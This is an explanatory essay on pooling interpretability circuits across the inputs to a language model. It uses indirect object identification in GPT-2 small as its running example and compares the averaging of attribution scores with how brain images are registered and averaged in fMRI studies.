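# How to combine circuits found on single inputs into one description of a model's computation

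## Circuits, inputs and the problem of pooling

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of which internal parts of a neural network produce a given behaviour and what each part does. Language models continue a text by predicting its next token (a word or piece of a word). In these models, researchers usually look for a circuit, a sparse set of parts and connections that reproduces much of the model's behaviour on some inputs. They can trace a circuit on a single input, but they usually want to explain how the model handles a whole class of inputs, such as all additions of two numbers. So they have to combine evidence from many inputs, and the traced computations may differ from one input to another. Brain imaging researchers have faced a similar difficulty for decades, because no two brains have quite the same layout and most studies report results for groups of people.

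### The model as a graph

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each input token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this running vector, called the residual stream, as a communication channel. Each layer reads from the stream, computes something and adds the result back in. The stream itself does no processing. At any depth, it is the sum of the original token vector and everything earlier layers have added. Each token position has its own stream.

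Layers contain attention heads and multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks. An attention head moves information between positions by assigning weights to the current and earlier tokens and copying something from those with the most weight. An MLP block transforms the information at each position separately. The heads in a layer work in parallel and their outputs add up, so a researcher can study each head separately. A component is any part of the model that researchers treat as one unit, usually a head or an MLP block.

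Since the stream is a sum, each component's input is the sum of the outputs of all the components before it. This makes the model a graph, with components as nodes and an edge wherever one component's output reaches another. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads that circuit researchers often study. The number is high for such a small model because each head has separate query, key and value inputs. The query and key together determine where the head attends, and the value determines what it copies. A useful circuit keeps perhaps one or two per cent of these edges. The computation that a circuit describes is called its mechanism, and two circuits with different edges may have the same mechanism.

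### Activation patching on one prompt

The standard test case is indirect object identification (IOI), a task that Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", and the correct next token is "Mary". John, whose name occurs twice, is the subject, and Mary is the indirect object. Researchers score the model by its logit difference, which is the logit (raw output score) for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". Across 100,000 such prompts, GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56 and gave the indirect object the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

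Activation patching shows which components contribute to that preference, and it takes three runs of the model. In the clean run, the researcher gives the model the original prompt and records the logit difference. In the counterfactual run, the researcher changes the prompt to remove the information of interest and saves every component's output. Hanna and colleagues replace the second "John" with a third name, such as "Sally", so that neither Mary nor John occurs twice and the model rates the two about equally likely. In the patched run, the model processes the clean prompt again, but the researcher replaces one component's output with the value saved from the counterfactual run and lets the rest of the computation proceed. If the logit difference is 3.5 in the clean run, about 0 in the counterfactual run and 2.5 in the patched run, then removing that component's information about the repeated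 name lowers the logit difference by 1.0.

Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 heads using a variant of patching that changes only chosen paths between components. At the second "John", some heads attend to the first one and write a signal that the name has occurred before. Heads at the final token read this signal and steer the attention of a later group, the name mover heads, away from "John". The name movers therefore attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name to the output.

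Patching results are easy to misread. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads that had previously done little compensated for the loss. The direction of the patch also matters, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Putting counterfactual values into a clean run tests whether a component is necessary, while putting clean values into a counterfactual run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. When heads are patched one at a time, only the sufficiency test finds two heads that can each do the job alone, and only the necessity test finds two heads that are both needed.

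Their other warning, which applies directly to pooling, is that patching finds only the components that handle the difference between the two prompts. A head that detects that the next word should be a name behaves the same way with "Sally" as with "John", so patching doesn't find it. The result also isn't guaranteed to hold for prompts outside the experiment.

### From scores to circuits

Patching every edge of GPT-2 small separately would take 32,491 patched runs for each prompt. Most researchers estimate the effects instead. An attribution score is an estimate of how much one edge or component affects the output on one input. For an edge from component u to component v, edge attribution patching computes it as

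score = (z′ − z) · ∇L

where z is u's output in the clean run, z′ is its output in the counterfactual run, and ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to v's input, meaning how fast the loss would change if that input shifted slightly. With the loss set to minus the logit difference, a positive score marks an edge that helps the model choose "Mary". Two forward passes and one backward pass give the scores of all the edges. The estimate extrapolates along a straight line, so it goes wrong where the slope happens to be flat at the clean input. Hanna and colleagues reduced this error by averaging the slope over several points between the counterfactual input and the clean one. Their variant did best on average at finding circuits when Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) compared methods in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability research.

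One way to get a per-input circuit is to keep the highest-scoring edges on one prompt. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, instead start at the model's output and work backwards, finding at each head which earlier components' outputs made it attend where it did. Their method needs one forward pass and no counterfactual prompt. On IOI prompts in GPT-2 small, its circuits average 85 nodes and 154 edges, where a node is a component at a particular token position.

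A pooled circuit is a single circuit that combines evidence from many inputs, most often by averaging each edge's score over a dataset before ranking the edges. Wang and colleagues also found a pooled circuit, made up of 26 heads, by averaging the effects of patching over many prompts they generated from 15 sentence templates.

To check a circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it. Ablation means replacing the output of a component or edge with a value that lacks the information in question: zero, an average over many prompts, or the value from a counterfactual run. Faithfulness is how much of the full model's behaviour remains afterwards. In the notation of Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, it is

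f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

Here m is the logit difference, C is the circuit, G is the full model and ∅ is the empty circuit (the model with everything ablated). A score of 1 means the circuit matches the full model, and 0 means it does no better than the empty circuit. Wang and colleagues used a simpler ratio without the empty-circuit baseline. Their circuit had a logit difference of about 3.10, which is 87% of the full model's 3.56.

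The faithfulness score f can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. GPT-2 small has heads that make it less likely to predict the correct name, and a circuit that omits them can outperform the full model, which pushes f above 1. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) also reports that small, reasonable-looking changes to the ablation method often shift the score considerably, so two scores are comparable only when they were computed with the same method.

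Faithfulness compares a circuit with the model. To compare two circuits with each other, researchers often use the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of edges the circuits share divided by the number found in either. Two circuits of 150 edges that share 100 have an overlap of 100/200, or 0.5, even though each has two thirds of its edges in common with the other. Hanna and colleagues found that circuits could overlap heavily with a reference circuit and still be less faithful than others, and concluded that measuring overlap cannot replace measuring faithfulness.

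### What pooling can do to a circuit

If the model does the same thing on every prompt, averaging edge scores removes the effects of each prompt's wording and leaves the shared computation. Averaging can mislead when the computation varies between prompts. An edge that scores +4 on half the prompts and −4 on the other half averages 0, so it drops out of the pooled circuit even though it matters on every prompt. An edge that scores +4 on half the prompts and 0 on the rest averages 2, the same as an edge that scores 2 on every prompt. If two edges matter only on opposite halves of the dataset, they may both survive the averaging, and the pooled circuit then shows them as parts of one computation, although the model never uses both on the same prompt.

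Something similar can happen even within IOI, where Franco and colleagues found that per-input circuits form distinct clusters. In GPT-2 small, these clusters depend heavily on the order of the names. A good faithfulness score does not rule out the problem. Rai and colleagues deliberately mixed two tasks that a model handles through different mechanisms, and the single circuit they found was about as faithful on each task as a circuit made for that task alone.

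### The comparison with brain imaging

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures a signal that depends on blood oxygen levels, an indirect sign of neural activity. The scanner divides the brain into small cubes called voxels and returns a value for each. Even a modest experiment produces a lot of data. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (2025) uses recordings of six adults reading 243 sentences, with about 200,000 values per person for each sentence.

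Brains vary in size and folding, and the same function can sit in somewhat different places in different people. Researchers therefore warp each person's image onto a shared template, a step called registration, and then average the images at each location to make a group map. Some maps also record the variation between people. The neuroscientist Evelina Fedorenko and her colleagues used scans of 800 people to build a probabilistic map of the language network. This kind of map gives the chance that a location belongs to the network in any one person. *Do Large Language Models Think Like the Brain?* (2025) describes the map as a way of dealing with individual differences.

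For circuits, the counterpart of a person is an input. Few interpretability papers draw this parallel explicitly, but *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) does. The researchers applied a group analysis from fMRI to 100 text samples and obtained ten template networks of neurons. They then compared these templates with networks found individually in another 100 samples, and many of the single-sample networks resembled a template. However, each network is a set of neurons whose outputs vary together. Unlike patching, the comparison does not test whether those neurons cause the model's output.

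Registration also has a counterpart, which is matching token roles across prompts. Wang and colleagues did this by hand for IOI, using a handful of roles such as the indirect object, the second occurrence of the subject and the final token. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) developed a general procedure that uses a schema to label spans of tokens by role. "War" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another can then both be labelled as the subject, despite their different lengths.

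| Brain imaging | Circuit tracing | Example from IOI |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Input | The prompt about Mary, John and the apple |
| Location in the brain | Component at a token position | A name mover head at the final token |
| One person's activation map | Per-input circuit | The edges traced on that prompt |
| Registration to a template | Matching of token roles | Labelling "Mary" as the indirect object wherever the name stands |
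| Group map | Pooled circuit | The 26 heads that Wang and colleagues found |

### Where the comparison breaks

An attention head has the same weights and the same place in the model's graph on every input, so researchers can average scores for edges between components without any warping, as long as they ignore token positions. In brain imaging, the same template location may fall in different functional areas in two people, even after registration. Comparing different models is closer to comparing brains. Trott points out in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited* that a head's number within its layer is arbitrary, so there is basically no reason to expect the head with the same number in another model to do the same job.

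The same token position can hold different roles in different prompts. In the prompt about the apple, the second token is "Mary", the indirect object, and the tenth is the repeated "John". In "After John and Mary had lunch at the park, John handed a book to", the second token is the subject and the tenth is a comma. Averaging by raw position would mix these roles. Wang and colleagues faced this problem when they computed average activations for their ablations, so they averaged only over prompts from the same template.

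The active features also change from input to input. A feature is a direction in the model's activations, found by a trained dictionary, that tends to represent one concept. A feature for Dallas will be active on a prompt about Dallas and inactive on most others, so two per-input graphs made of features may have few nodes in common. Even a head that appears in two circuits may do different things in each. Franco and colleagues found that heads received systematically different signals in different clusters of IOI prompts, and that the same components often carried language-specific signals when the prompts were in different languages. Because heads are fixed, researchers do not have to locate them again on each input, but they still have to find out what each head does there.

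The quality of the data also differs. A researcher studying a model can rerun a prompt, recover the same activations and check a doubtful edge by patching it while the rest of the computation runs as usual. Circuit results still vary, mainly with the choice of prompts and the approximations in attribution scores. An fMRI scan records activity without intervening on it, and the signal is noisy enough that *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* keeps only the 10% of voxels with the most reliable responses. Lessons from brain imaging about measurement noise therefore apply less readily to circuits than lessons about misaligned locations, and both rest on analogy until someone tests them on a model.

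Finally, the researcher chooses the population of inputs. A brain study samples from an existing population of people, and its group map estimates something about that population. IOI prompts are generated from templates. Wang and colleagues wrote 15, and Mueller and colleagues used 43. If four fifths of the prompts put the indirect object first, the pooled circuit will be weighted towards whatever the model does with that order, and no fact outside the experiment makes four fifths the right share. But the researcher can also generate hundreds more prompts of whichever kind looks unusual, which is far harder to do with people.

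Researchers disagree about how to combine circuits. The most common view is that averaging over many inputs is the right default, because it shows what the inputs share. Haklay and colleagues would align the inputs first, so that each average combines tokens with the same role. Grouping prompts by their circuits, as Franco and colleagues do, can also mislead. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that circuits with different edges can be versions of a single mechanism, so a difference in structure doesn't by itself show a difference in computation.

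## The case for averaging over inputs

Some edges in the circuit traced on the prompt about Mary, John and the apple may matter only because of the name "Mary" or the word "apple". Averaging each edge's scores over many prompts produces a pooled circuit, which supports a claim about the whole task. Other researchers can test that claim on new prompts and compare the pooled circuit with their own.

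### The average as an estimate

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat finding a circuit as a problem of statistical estimation. Write s(e; x, x′) for the attribution score of edge e on a clean prompt x with counterfactual prompt x′. The edge's population score is

μ(e) = E[s(e; x, x′)]

where E is the expected value over the prompt pairs in some distribution, such as all the IOI sentences that a set of templates and names can produce. Running every pair is rarely practical, so researchers draw n pairs and take the mean of their scores as an estimate of μ(e).

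The choice of counterfactuals is part of the definition of the population score. Mueller and colleagues point out that if the counterfactual swaps a name for a random one, the task becomes choosing the indirect object over a random name, which is different from producing the indirect object. Two studies that use the same sentences with different counterfactuals therefore estimate different population scores, and they may find different circuits even if neither made a mistake.

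Averaging removes much of what is peculiar to single prompts. Suppose an edge has a population mean score of 0.4 and its scores on single prompts have a standard deviation of 1. On any one prompt, the edge could easily look harmful. The mean over 100 independent prompts has a standard error of 0.1, so it will usually land between 0.2 and 0.6. Méloux and colleagues found that real scores on IOI vary a great deal from prompt to prompt.

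Researchers can also use a pooled circuit to make predictions about prompts they didn't use to find it. For MIB, Mueller and colleagues divided their IOI templates, names and objects into separate groups, so the private test set contains names and objects that no researcher has seen. To score a ranking of edges, they build circuits of many sizes from it and average how far each circuit's faithfulness is from 1. This average is the circuit-model distance (CMD), and 0 is a perfect match. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report private-test results for four models in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*. On IOI, one averaged ranking per model had a CMD between 0.01 and 0.04, while random rankings scored about 0.7. The same method scored 0.22 for Llama 3.1 8B on a harder set of school science questions, whose wording varies much more.

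These figures are good evidence that averaged scores carry over to new names and objects, but they are less informative about small circuits. Half of the CMD comes from circuits with more than half of the model's edges, and at that size most rankings do well. Hanna and colleagues looked at much smaller IOI circuits in GPT-2 small, and the faithfulness of those built from estimated scores levelled off at about 0.6.

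Having one circuit per task also lets researchers compare tasks. In transfer tests, Hanna and colleagues measured the faithfulness of one task's circuit on another task. Their circuit for hypernyms (completing "diamonds, and other" with "gems") had a faithfulness of 0.61 on naming the country that a capital belongs to, while the capital circuit reached only 0.2 on hypernyms. If each circuit had been traced on a single prompt, any difference might have come from the prompts rather than the tasks.

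### From scores to a pooled circuit

Rai and colleagues describe the pipeline that most circuit studies use. The researcher chooses a dataset to represent the task, scores every edge on every prompt, and ranks the edges by their average score. The circuit is the smallest set of top-ranked edges that reaches a target faithfulness, generally at least 80%, on held-out prompts. The researcher doesn't check whether the model treats all the prompts the same way, so the circuit may combine two mechanisms.

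Hanna and colleagues rank edges by absolute score, which keeps those with a strong negative effect on the task. Taking the highest signed scores instead gives a circuit that performs the task better but leaves out parts of the model that suppress the behaviour. The top-ranked edges may not form a path from the input to the output, so Hanna and colleagues build the circuit backwards from the output, each time adding the highest-ranked edge that connects to what they already have.

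Most of the methods differ in how they score edges. Wang and colleagues (2022) found the IOI circuit largely by hand. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC, which works backwards from the model's output and tests the edges into each component one at a time. To test an edge, ACDC replaces its activation with the counterfactual one and measures the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the resulting predictions and those of the intact model, averaged over the dataset. KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. If removing the edge raises this average by less than a threshold τ, ACDC deletes the edge permanently.

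Conmy and colleagues tried ACDC on Greater-Than, a task in which GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and researchers had already found all 68 by hand. ACDC takes a lot of compute because every edge needs its own run over the dataset.

In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) avoided those runs with edge attribution patching (EAP), which scores each edge by (z′ − z) · ∇L, a first-order Taylor estimate of the change in loss. They averaged the absolute scores over prompt pairs and kept the top k edges. EAP recovered hand-found circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks, although its scores were poor estimates of the true patching effects. On a task about Python documentation, the scores correlated weakly with the true effects (R² = 0.27) and overstated them by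 a factor of about two. A ranking can still be useful with errors of this size if the important edges come out near the top.

EAP-IG (EAP with integrated gradients) is the variant that averages the gradient over several points to avoid flat spots. With m points on the line between the two prompts, it computes

score = (z′ − z) · (1/m) Σ ∇L(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)), summed over k = 1, …, m

Here x and x′ stand for the prompts' token vectors, since strings of text can't be blended. Hanna and colleagues used five points between x and x′. On subject–verb agreement, EAP's circuits in GPT-2 small were completely unfaithful until they contained 1,000 edges, partly because many of the chosen heads had no incoming edges. EAP-IG avoided this by giving a high score to the edge from the input to the first MLP block. But on IOI, both methods did clearly worse than exact patching, whose circuits quickly passed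 0.8 faithfulness.

A larger dataset doesn't correct an error that a method makes in the same direction on most prompts. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) gives an example from IOI, a head that detects repeated tokens. The head ranks 7th by exact patching but 27th by attribution patching, which estimates its effect at less than a quarter of the true size. Adding a second-order term to the estimate raised recovery of the 20 reference heads from 95% to 100%.

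### The methods that lead now

Newer methods have overtaken EAP-IG since MIB appeared in 2025. Later that year, a team in the competition that Arad and colleagues describe outperformed it on several tasks by averaging the scores from four methods. In September 2026, the top method on the MIB leaderboard was MAttr, described in *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026). MAttr learns a score for each edge by gradient descent. Each training step draws a prompt pair and a circuit size k at random, moves the activations of edges outside the top k towards their counterfactual values, and adjusts the scores so that the model keeps its original answer. This produces one ranking of edges that minimises the expected loss over prompts and circuit sizes.

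MAttr's average score on the leaderboard was 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. The leaderboard's main measure is the circuit performance ratio (CPR), the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size. A circuit that matched the model at every size would score 1, so 5.6 means that MAttr's circuits favour the correct answer far more strongly than the full model does. Arora and colleagues themselves criticise CPR for rewarding this overshooting and for giving little weight to small circuits. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) reports that a newer method, JuntaLearner, beat MAttr's released circuits on MIB's public test set by CMD, which penalises overshooting.

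Backup heads can mask the effect of the name movers, and averaging over prompts does not fix this. JuntaLearner addresses the problem by scoring sets of heads together. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues scored the two groups by ordinary patching, the backup heads scored 0.74 and the name movers 0.14. They then held some of the later heads at their clean values so that those heads could not compensate, and the name movers scored 1.16 and the backup heads 0.60.

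Both new methods still average over prompts and return one ranking per task. This is only weak evidence for pooling, because MIB requires a team to submit one set of edge scores for each model and task, or one circuit at each size. A method that found two different circuits for two kinds of prompt would have to merge them before submission. MIB also includes only tasks for which researchers can readily build counterfactuals. *Beyond Patching* (2026) notes that this is much harder for naturalistic text and for behaviour that takes several steps.

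### Other ways of pooling

The mean is one of several ways to combine scores, and the choice can decide which edge looks most important. Take three edges scored on four inputs:

| Edge | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 | Mean | Mean absolute score | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| b | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| c | 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.2 |

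Which edge should rank first depends on what we want to measure. Edge b has the highest mean score, edge a has the highest mean absolute score, and edge c has the highest maximum score.

The mean measures how much an edge contributes to average performance on the task. It is the right choice if the inputs are a fair sample of the population and the edge does about the same thing on each. However, edge c's mean is close to edge b's because of a single input.

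The mean absolute score shows how much an edge matters on a typical input, whether it helps or hurts. It suits a dataset in which the direction of an effect may vary, but it requires accurate scores. If the model never uses an edge, but estimation error adds 0.5 to its score on half the inputs and subtracts 0.5 on the rest, the mean score is correctly 0 while the mean absolute score is 0.5. This ranks the unused edge above edge b, and averaging over more inputs would not lower that score.

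The maximum picks out edges that matter a great deal on at least one input. This is useful for finding rare mechanisms if the largest scores are accurate. However, one badly estimated score is enough to put an edge at the top of the ranking, and an edge's maximum can rise but never fall as the dataset grows.

The remaining rules combine per-input circuits instead of scores. An edge counts as present on an input if its absolute score there is at least 0.3. Input 1 then has a circuit of a, b and c, while each of the other inputs has only a and b. The union, which keeps every edge present on at least one input, contains all three edges. The intersection, which keeps only edges present on every input, contains a and b. A 75% frequency threshold, which keeps edges present on at least three of the four inputs, also gives a and b. If b's score on one input fell to 0.2, the intersection would lose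 b, but the frequency threshold would keep it.

All three rules depend on the cutoff and on how they treat signs. With a cutoff of 0.5, edge b would drop out of every per-input circuit, although it has the highest mean. If only scores of +0.3 or more counted, edge a would be present on just two inputs, and b would be the only edge in the intersection.

The union and the intersection both become less reliable as the dataset grows. Suppose that tracing wrongly includes an unused edge on 1% of inputs, independently each time. After 50 inputs, the edge has a 39% chance of being in the union. If all of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges were unused, the union would contain almost 13,000 of them. An edge that the model uses on every input, and that tracing detects 95% of the time, has only an 8% chance of being in the intersection of 50 circuits. The union is therefore useful only if tracing very rarely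 includes unused edges, and the intersection only if it very rarely misses used ones. Keeping the edges that appear in at least 75% of the circuits would classify both example edges correctly almost every time, but it would also discard any edge that the model uses on half the inputs.

### Scores that cancel

A plain average drops edge a, despite its large effect on every input, because its positive and negative scores cancel. In IOI, an edge that pushed the model towards the first name in the sentence could behave like this, since it would help when the indirect object comes first and hurt when the subject does. Taking the absolute value of the mean doesn't recover such an edge, so the researcher has to take absolute values before averaging.

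Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, do this, and they also measure how much cancellation there is. Their cancellation ratio for a component is

1 − |Σs| / Σ|s|

where both sums run over the prompt pairs. It is 0 if all the effects have the same sign and 1 if they cancel completely. The same formula gives 1 for edge a and 0 for edges b and c. Kramár and colleagues found that cancellation was frequent on IOI, even though their 120 prompt pairs came from one template and six first names. They did not test how often it led a method to miss an important component. Cancellation can also happen earlier, when researchers sum an edge's scores over token positions.

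How much the scores cancel depends on the mix of inputs. If edge a scores +1 on a share p of the prompts and −1 on the rest, its mean is 2p − 1. In a ranking by the absolute value of the mean, edge a ranks above edge b when p is above 0.7 or below 0.3. A researcher could therefore move edge a from the bottom of the ranking to the top by changing only the proportion of sentences that begin with the indirect object.

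A faithfulness test may not reveal the omission. Suppose a circuit leaves out edge a and effects add up. The logit difference then falls by 1 on two inputs and rises by 1 on the other two, so the average is unchanged. Faithfulness usually compares average logit differences, so it would still be 1. KL divergence is safer. It is never negative, so when ACDC tests the first edge of an intact model, a change on one input can't offset a change on another. Comparing the circuit with the model on each input separately would also expose the problem.

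Arad and colleagues describe a team that drew many samples from the training prompts, with replacement, and kept only the edges whose scores had a consistent sign across samples. Together with other changes to edge selection, this gave a higher CPR than EAP-IG in seven of nine comparisons. Arad and colleagues suggest that the filter may help by suppressing components with strong but inconsistent effects. Edge a would be among the first edges removed. That is reasonable if its sign changes because of estimation error, but if the sign changes with the order of the names, the filter removes part of the mechanism the model uses to distinguish the two kinds of sentence.

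## How brain images are aligned and what misalignment does to the average

Edge scores can cancel in an average even if every score is accurate. Averages of brain images can also be wrong because of errors in registration, the step that aligns the images before averaging.

### From coordinates to cortical features

Early brain imaging studies reported positions as coordinates, an idea borrowed from neurosurgery (Coalson, Van Essen and Glasser, 2018, *The impact of traditional neuroimaging methods on the spatial localization of cortical areas*). Talairach and Tournoux published a standard coordinate space in 1988 and marked roughly where the areas of Brodmann's 1909 map of the cortex lay in it. Researchers later mapped this space to the Montreal Neurological Institute (MNI) template, an average of many people's brains. These coordinates are imprecise. Thacker (2003), in *A Critical Analysis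 of Voxel Based Morphometry (VBM)*, put the resolution of Talairach-style atlases at no better than 15 mm.

Registration to the MNI template usually starts with a linear step, which shifts, rotates and scales the whole brain. A nonlinear warp then moves different parts of the brain by different amounts. A typical algorithm looks for the warp φ that minimises

C(φ) = Σ (T(x) − I(φ(x)))² + λR(φ)

where T(x) is the brightness of the template at point x, I(φ(x)) is the brightness of the person's image at the matching point, R(φ) measures how violently the warp distorts the brain, and λ sets the penalty for distortion. Nothing in this formula refers to what the tissue does. A warp can match the grey and white matter well and still put one person's language area on top of another person's motor area.

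The cortex's folds make brain volumes hard to align because they vary greatly from person to person. Some people have two ridges where most have one. Surface methods avoid part of the problem by treating the cortex as a sheet. Software traces the sheet in each person's scan, inflates it to a sphere and shifts points along the sphere's surface until the folds match those of a template. This makes the alignment two-dimensional and prevents it from matching cortex to white matter.

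Matching folds is an indirect way to match areas, because the borders between areas don't follow the folds closely over much of the cortex. Glasser, Coalson and colleagues (2016), in *A multi-modal parcellation of human cerebral cortex*, therefore used folds only for a gentle first alignment. A second, stronger stage matched features that follow the areas more closely: the amount of myelin (the fatty insulation around nerve fibres), networks of regions whose activity rises and falls together at rest, and maps of visual space. The team had previously found that matching the folds more aggressively slightly weakened group results on tasks, which suggests that a tighter fit to the folds can make the areas line up less well across people.

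### What smoothing does

Most studies smooth the images after registration, or sometimes before it. Smoothing replaces each voxel's value with a weighted average of the values around it. The weights follow a bell curve, whose width researchers report as its full width at half maximum. At a width of 8 mm, a voxel 4 mm away gets half the weight of the voxel in the centre.

Smoothing averages neighbouring voxels, which cancels some of their noise, so weak effects can reach statistical significance in small samples. It also helped researchers meet the assumptions of Gaussian random-field theory, a popular method for judging significance across a whole image. Many researchers also expected smoothing to compensate for misalignment, because if two people's active patches miss each other by 5 mm, spreading both patches out makes them overlap.

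However, the overlap doesn't put either patch in the right place. The cortex is about 2.6 mm thick on average, so smoothing by 8 mm in the volume mixes each area's signal with white matter, fluid and cortex on the far side of a fold. Coalson and colleagues report that 8 mm is nevertheless the most common choice in published studies and the default in the most widely used software. Smoothing along the surface does less damage because it doesn't cross folds, but smoothing by 15 mm this way harmed localisation about as much as volume registration with no smoothing.

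### How much the method of alignment matters

To measure the effect of misalignment, Coalson and colleagues first labelled the cortical areas separately in each of 210 healthy young adults. They used a classifier trained to recognise 360 areas, 180 in each hemisphere, from their combinations of features. They then applied different kinds of registration and smoothing to the labelled brains, and calculated the share of people who had a given area at each location. An area's peak overlap is the highest share it reaches at any location. If it is 0.7, 30% of people have something else even at the best location.

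Without any smoothing, registration by features on the surface did much better than nonlinear registration in the volume:

| Measure | Volume registration | Feature-based surface registration |
|---|---|---|
| Mean peak overlap across the 360 areas | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| Areas with a peak overlap of 100% | 3 | 54 |
| Median share of an area's signal that falls inside its outline on the group map (2 mm voxels) | 0.37 | 0.56 |
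| Share of cortex where the likeliest area is present in over 80% of people | 3.3% | 49.6% |
| Share of cortex where the likeliest area is present in under half of people | 65.5% | 9.0% |

The volume method did well in places where folds vary little, such as the central sulcus, the groove between the motor cortex and the cortex that handles touch. Sharper scans helped it very little, since better measurements of each person are of limited use if the alignment between people is poor. In a simulation, shrinking the voxels from 2 mm to 0.7 mm raised the share of signal inside the group outline from 0.37 to 0.41 with volume registration and from 0.56 to 0.67 with surface registration.

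Most traditional studies also smooth the volume, which widens the gap. With 8 mm of smoothing, the median peak overlap was 0.340, against 0.967 for the best surface method without smoothing. This ratio is the basis for the claim that the most common traditional approach localises areas only 35% as well as the best one. The ratio was almost the same for the median share of signal inside the group outline, 0.200 to 0.564.

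Coalson, Van Essen and Glasser all helped to build the method that performed best. They had also used it to align the data from which the 360 areas were defined, so the test could have been circular, but they took several precautions. The classifier recognised areas by their features and used position only to limit its search to a zone extending 30 mm beyond each area's usual outline. None of the 210 people was related to anyone whose data had been used to make the map or train the classifier. A second version of the registration algorithm that had not been used to define the areas gave very similar results.

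These precautions don't remove the problem completely. The classifier and the registration both use a person's myelin and resting-state maps, so an error in those maps could shift the area's label and its alignment together. But this problem affects only the gain from aligning by features instead of folds, which is about a quarter of the total improvement. Another quarter comes from using the surface instead of the volume, and half comes from leaving out the smoothing. Without the gain from features, the best method would still score more than twice as high as the traditional one.

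The 35% figure measures how well a study can locate a single area. The simulated signal filled one area evenly and stopped at its border. Blurring would do less harm to a response that covers several neighbouring areas.

### Blurred, merged and missing areas

Blurring is the simplest artefact. Suppose an area responds with a strength of 1 in everyone and the cortex around it doesn't respond. If the peak overlap is 0.7, the group map never rises above 0.7, and it shows a weak response over a region larger than the area is in any one person. Area 3b, which handles touch, had a peak overlap of 0.92 after volume registration. Its peak fell markedly after 4 mm of smoothing and further after 8 mm, while its apparent size grew. Nobody could tell from the group map alone whether people responded strongly in slightly different places or weakly over a wide region.

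Two neighbouring areas can also merge into what looks like one area with two functions. In *Surface-based analysis increases the specificity of cortical activation patterns and connectivity results*, Brodoehl, Gaser and colleagues (2020) scanned 19 people while puffs of air touched two of their fingers. Touch should activate the somatosensory cortex, just behind the central sulcus. When the researchers smoothed the volume by 9 mm, they also found 217 active points on the ridge in front of the sulcus, which belongs to the motor cortex. When they smoothed along the surface instead, they found none there. The results differed because the cortex folds between the two areas, which put one pair of points 4 mm apart in the volume but about 40 mm apart on the surface. The researchers concluded that the motor response was contamination from the somatosensory cortex.

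Misalignment can make separate brain areas look like one in the average, even without smoothing. If a template location falls in a language area in half the people and in an eye-movement area in the other half, the average will show a response to both stories and eye movements there, even if no one in the group has an area that responds to both. Averaging circuits by raw token position carries a similar risk.

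Misalignment can also hide an effect. Suppose an area's response is 1 in each of 20 people, and measurement noise has a standard deviation of 2. With perfect alignment, the expected t statistic is about 1/(2/√20) = 2.2, just above the usual threshold of 2.1. If only 40% of people have the area at the location tested, the mean response there falls to 0.4 and the expected t falls to about 0.9, so the study would probably miss the area even though it still responds in all 20 people.

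Li, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Performing group-level functional image analyses based on homologous functional regions*, found evidence of such losses in real data. They first used all 677 people in their sample to identify the regions that respond to several tasks, then tried to find the same regions with only 20 to 50 people. They detected more of these regions when they located each one separately in each person than when they took its position from an atlas, even when they had aligned the data by features. Because they judged these results against the full-sample regions, the comparison shows greater sensitivity in small groups but can't reveal an effect that the full sample missed.

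### False differences between people

The fourth artefact is a difference that registration creates, and it caused a long dispute about voxel-based morphometry. This method compares the amount of grey matter in two groups, such as patients and healthy people. In the procedure described in *Voxel-based morphometry* (2000), researchers register everyone's scan to the same template, pick out the grey matter, smooth it and test for a group difference at every voxel. If a voxel has less grey matter in the patients, they may have lost tissue, or the warp may have fitted their brains less well and left their grey matter slightly to one side of the voxel.

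In a 2001 article, Fred Bookstein argued that researchers should not use voxel-based morphometry on imperfectly registered images. In a workshop paper that year, which Thacker quotes, he wrote that significant changes would be "a function of misregistration as much as true geometric variation". Ashburner and Friston defended the method in *Why voxel-based morphometry should be used*, published in the same journal issue as Bookstein's article. They agreed that findings can reflect systematic registration errors, but maintained that Bookstein had misunderstood the method's purpose and that his statistical objection to testing smooth data one voxel at a time had no consequence for real, noisy data.

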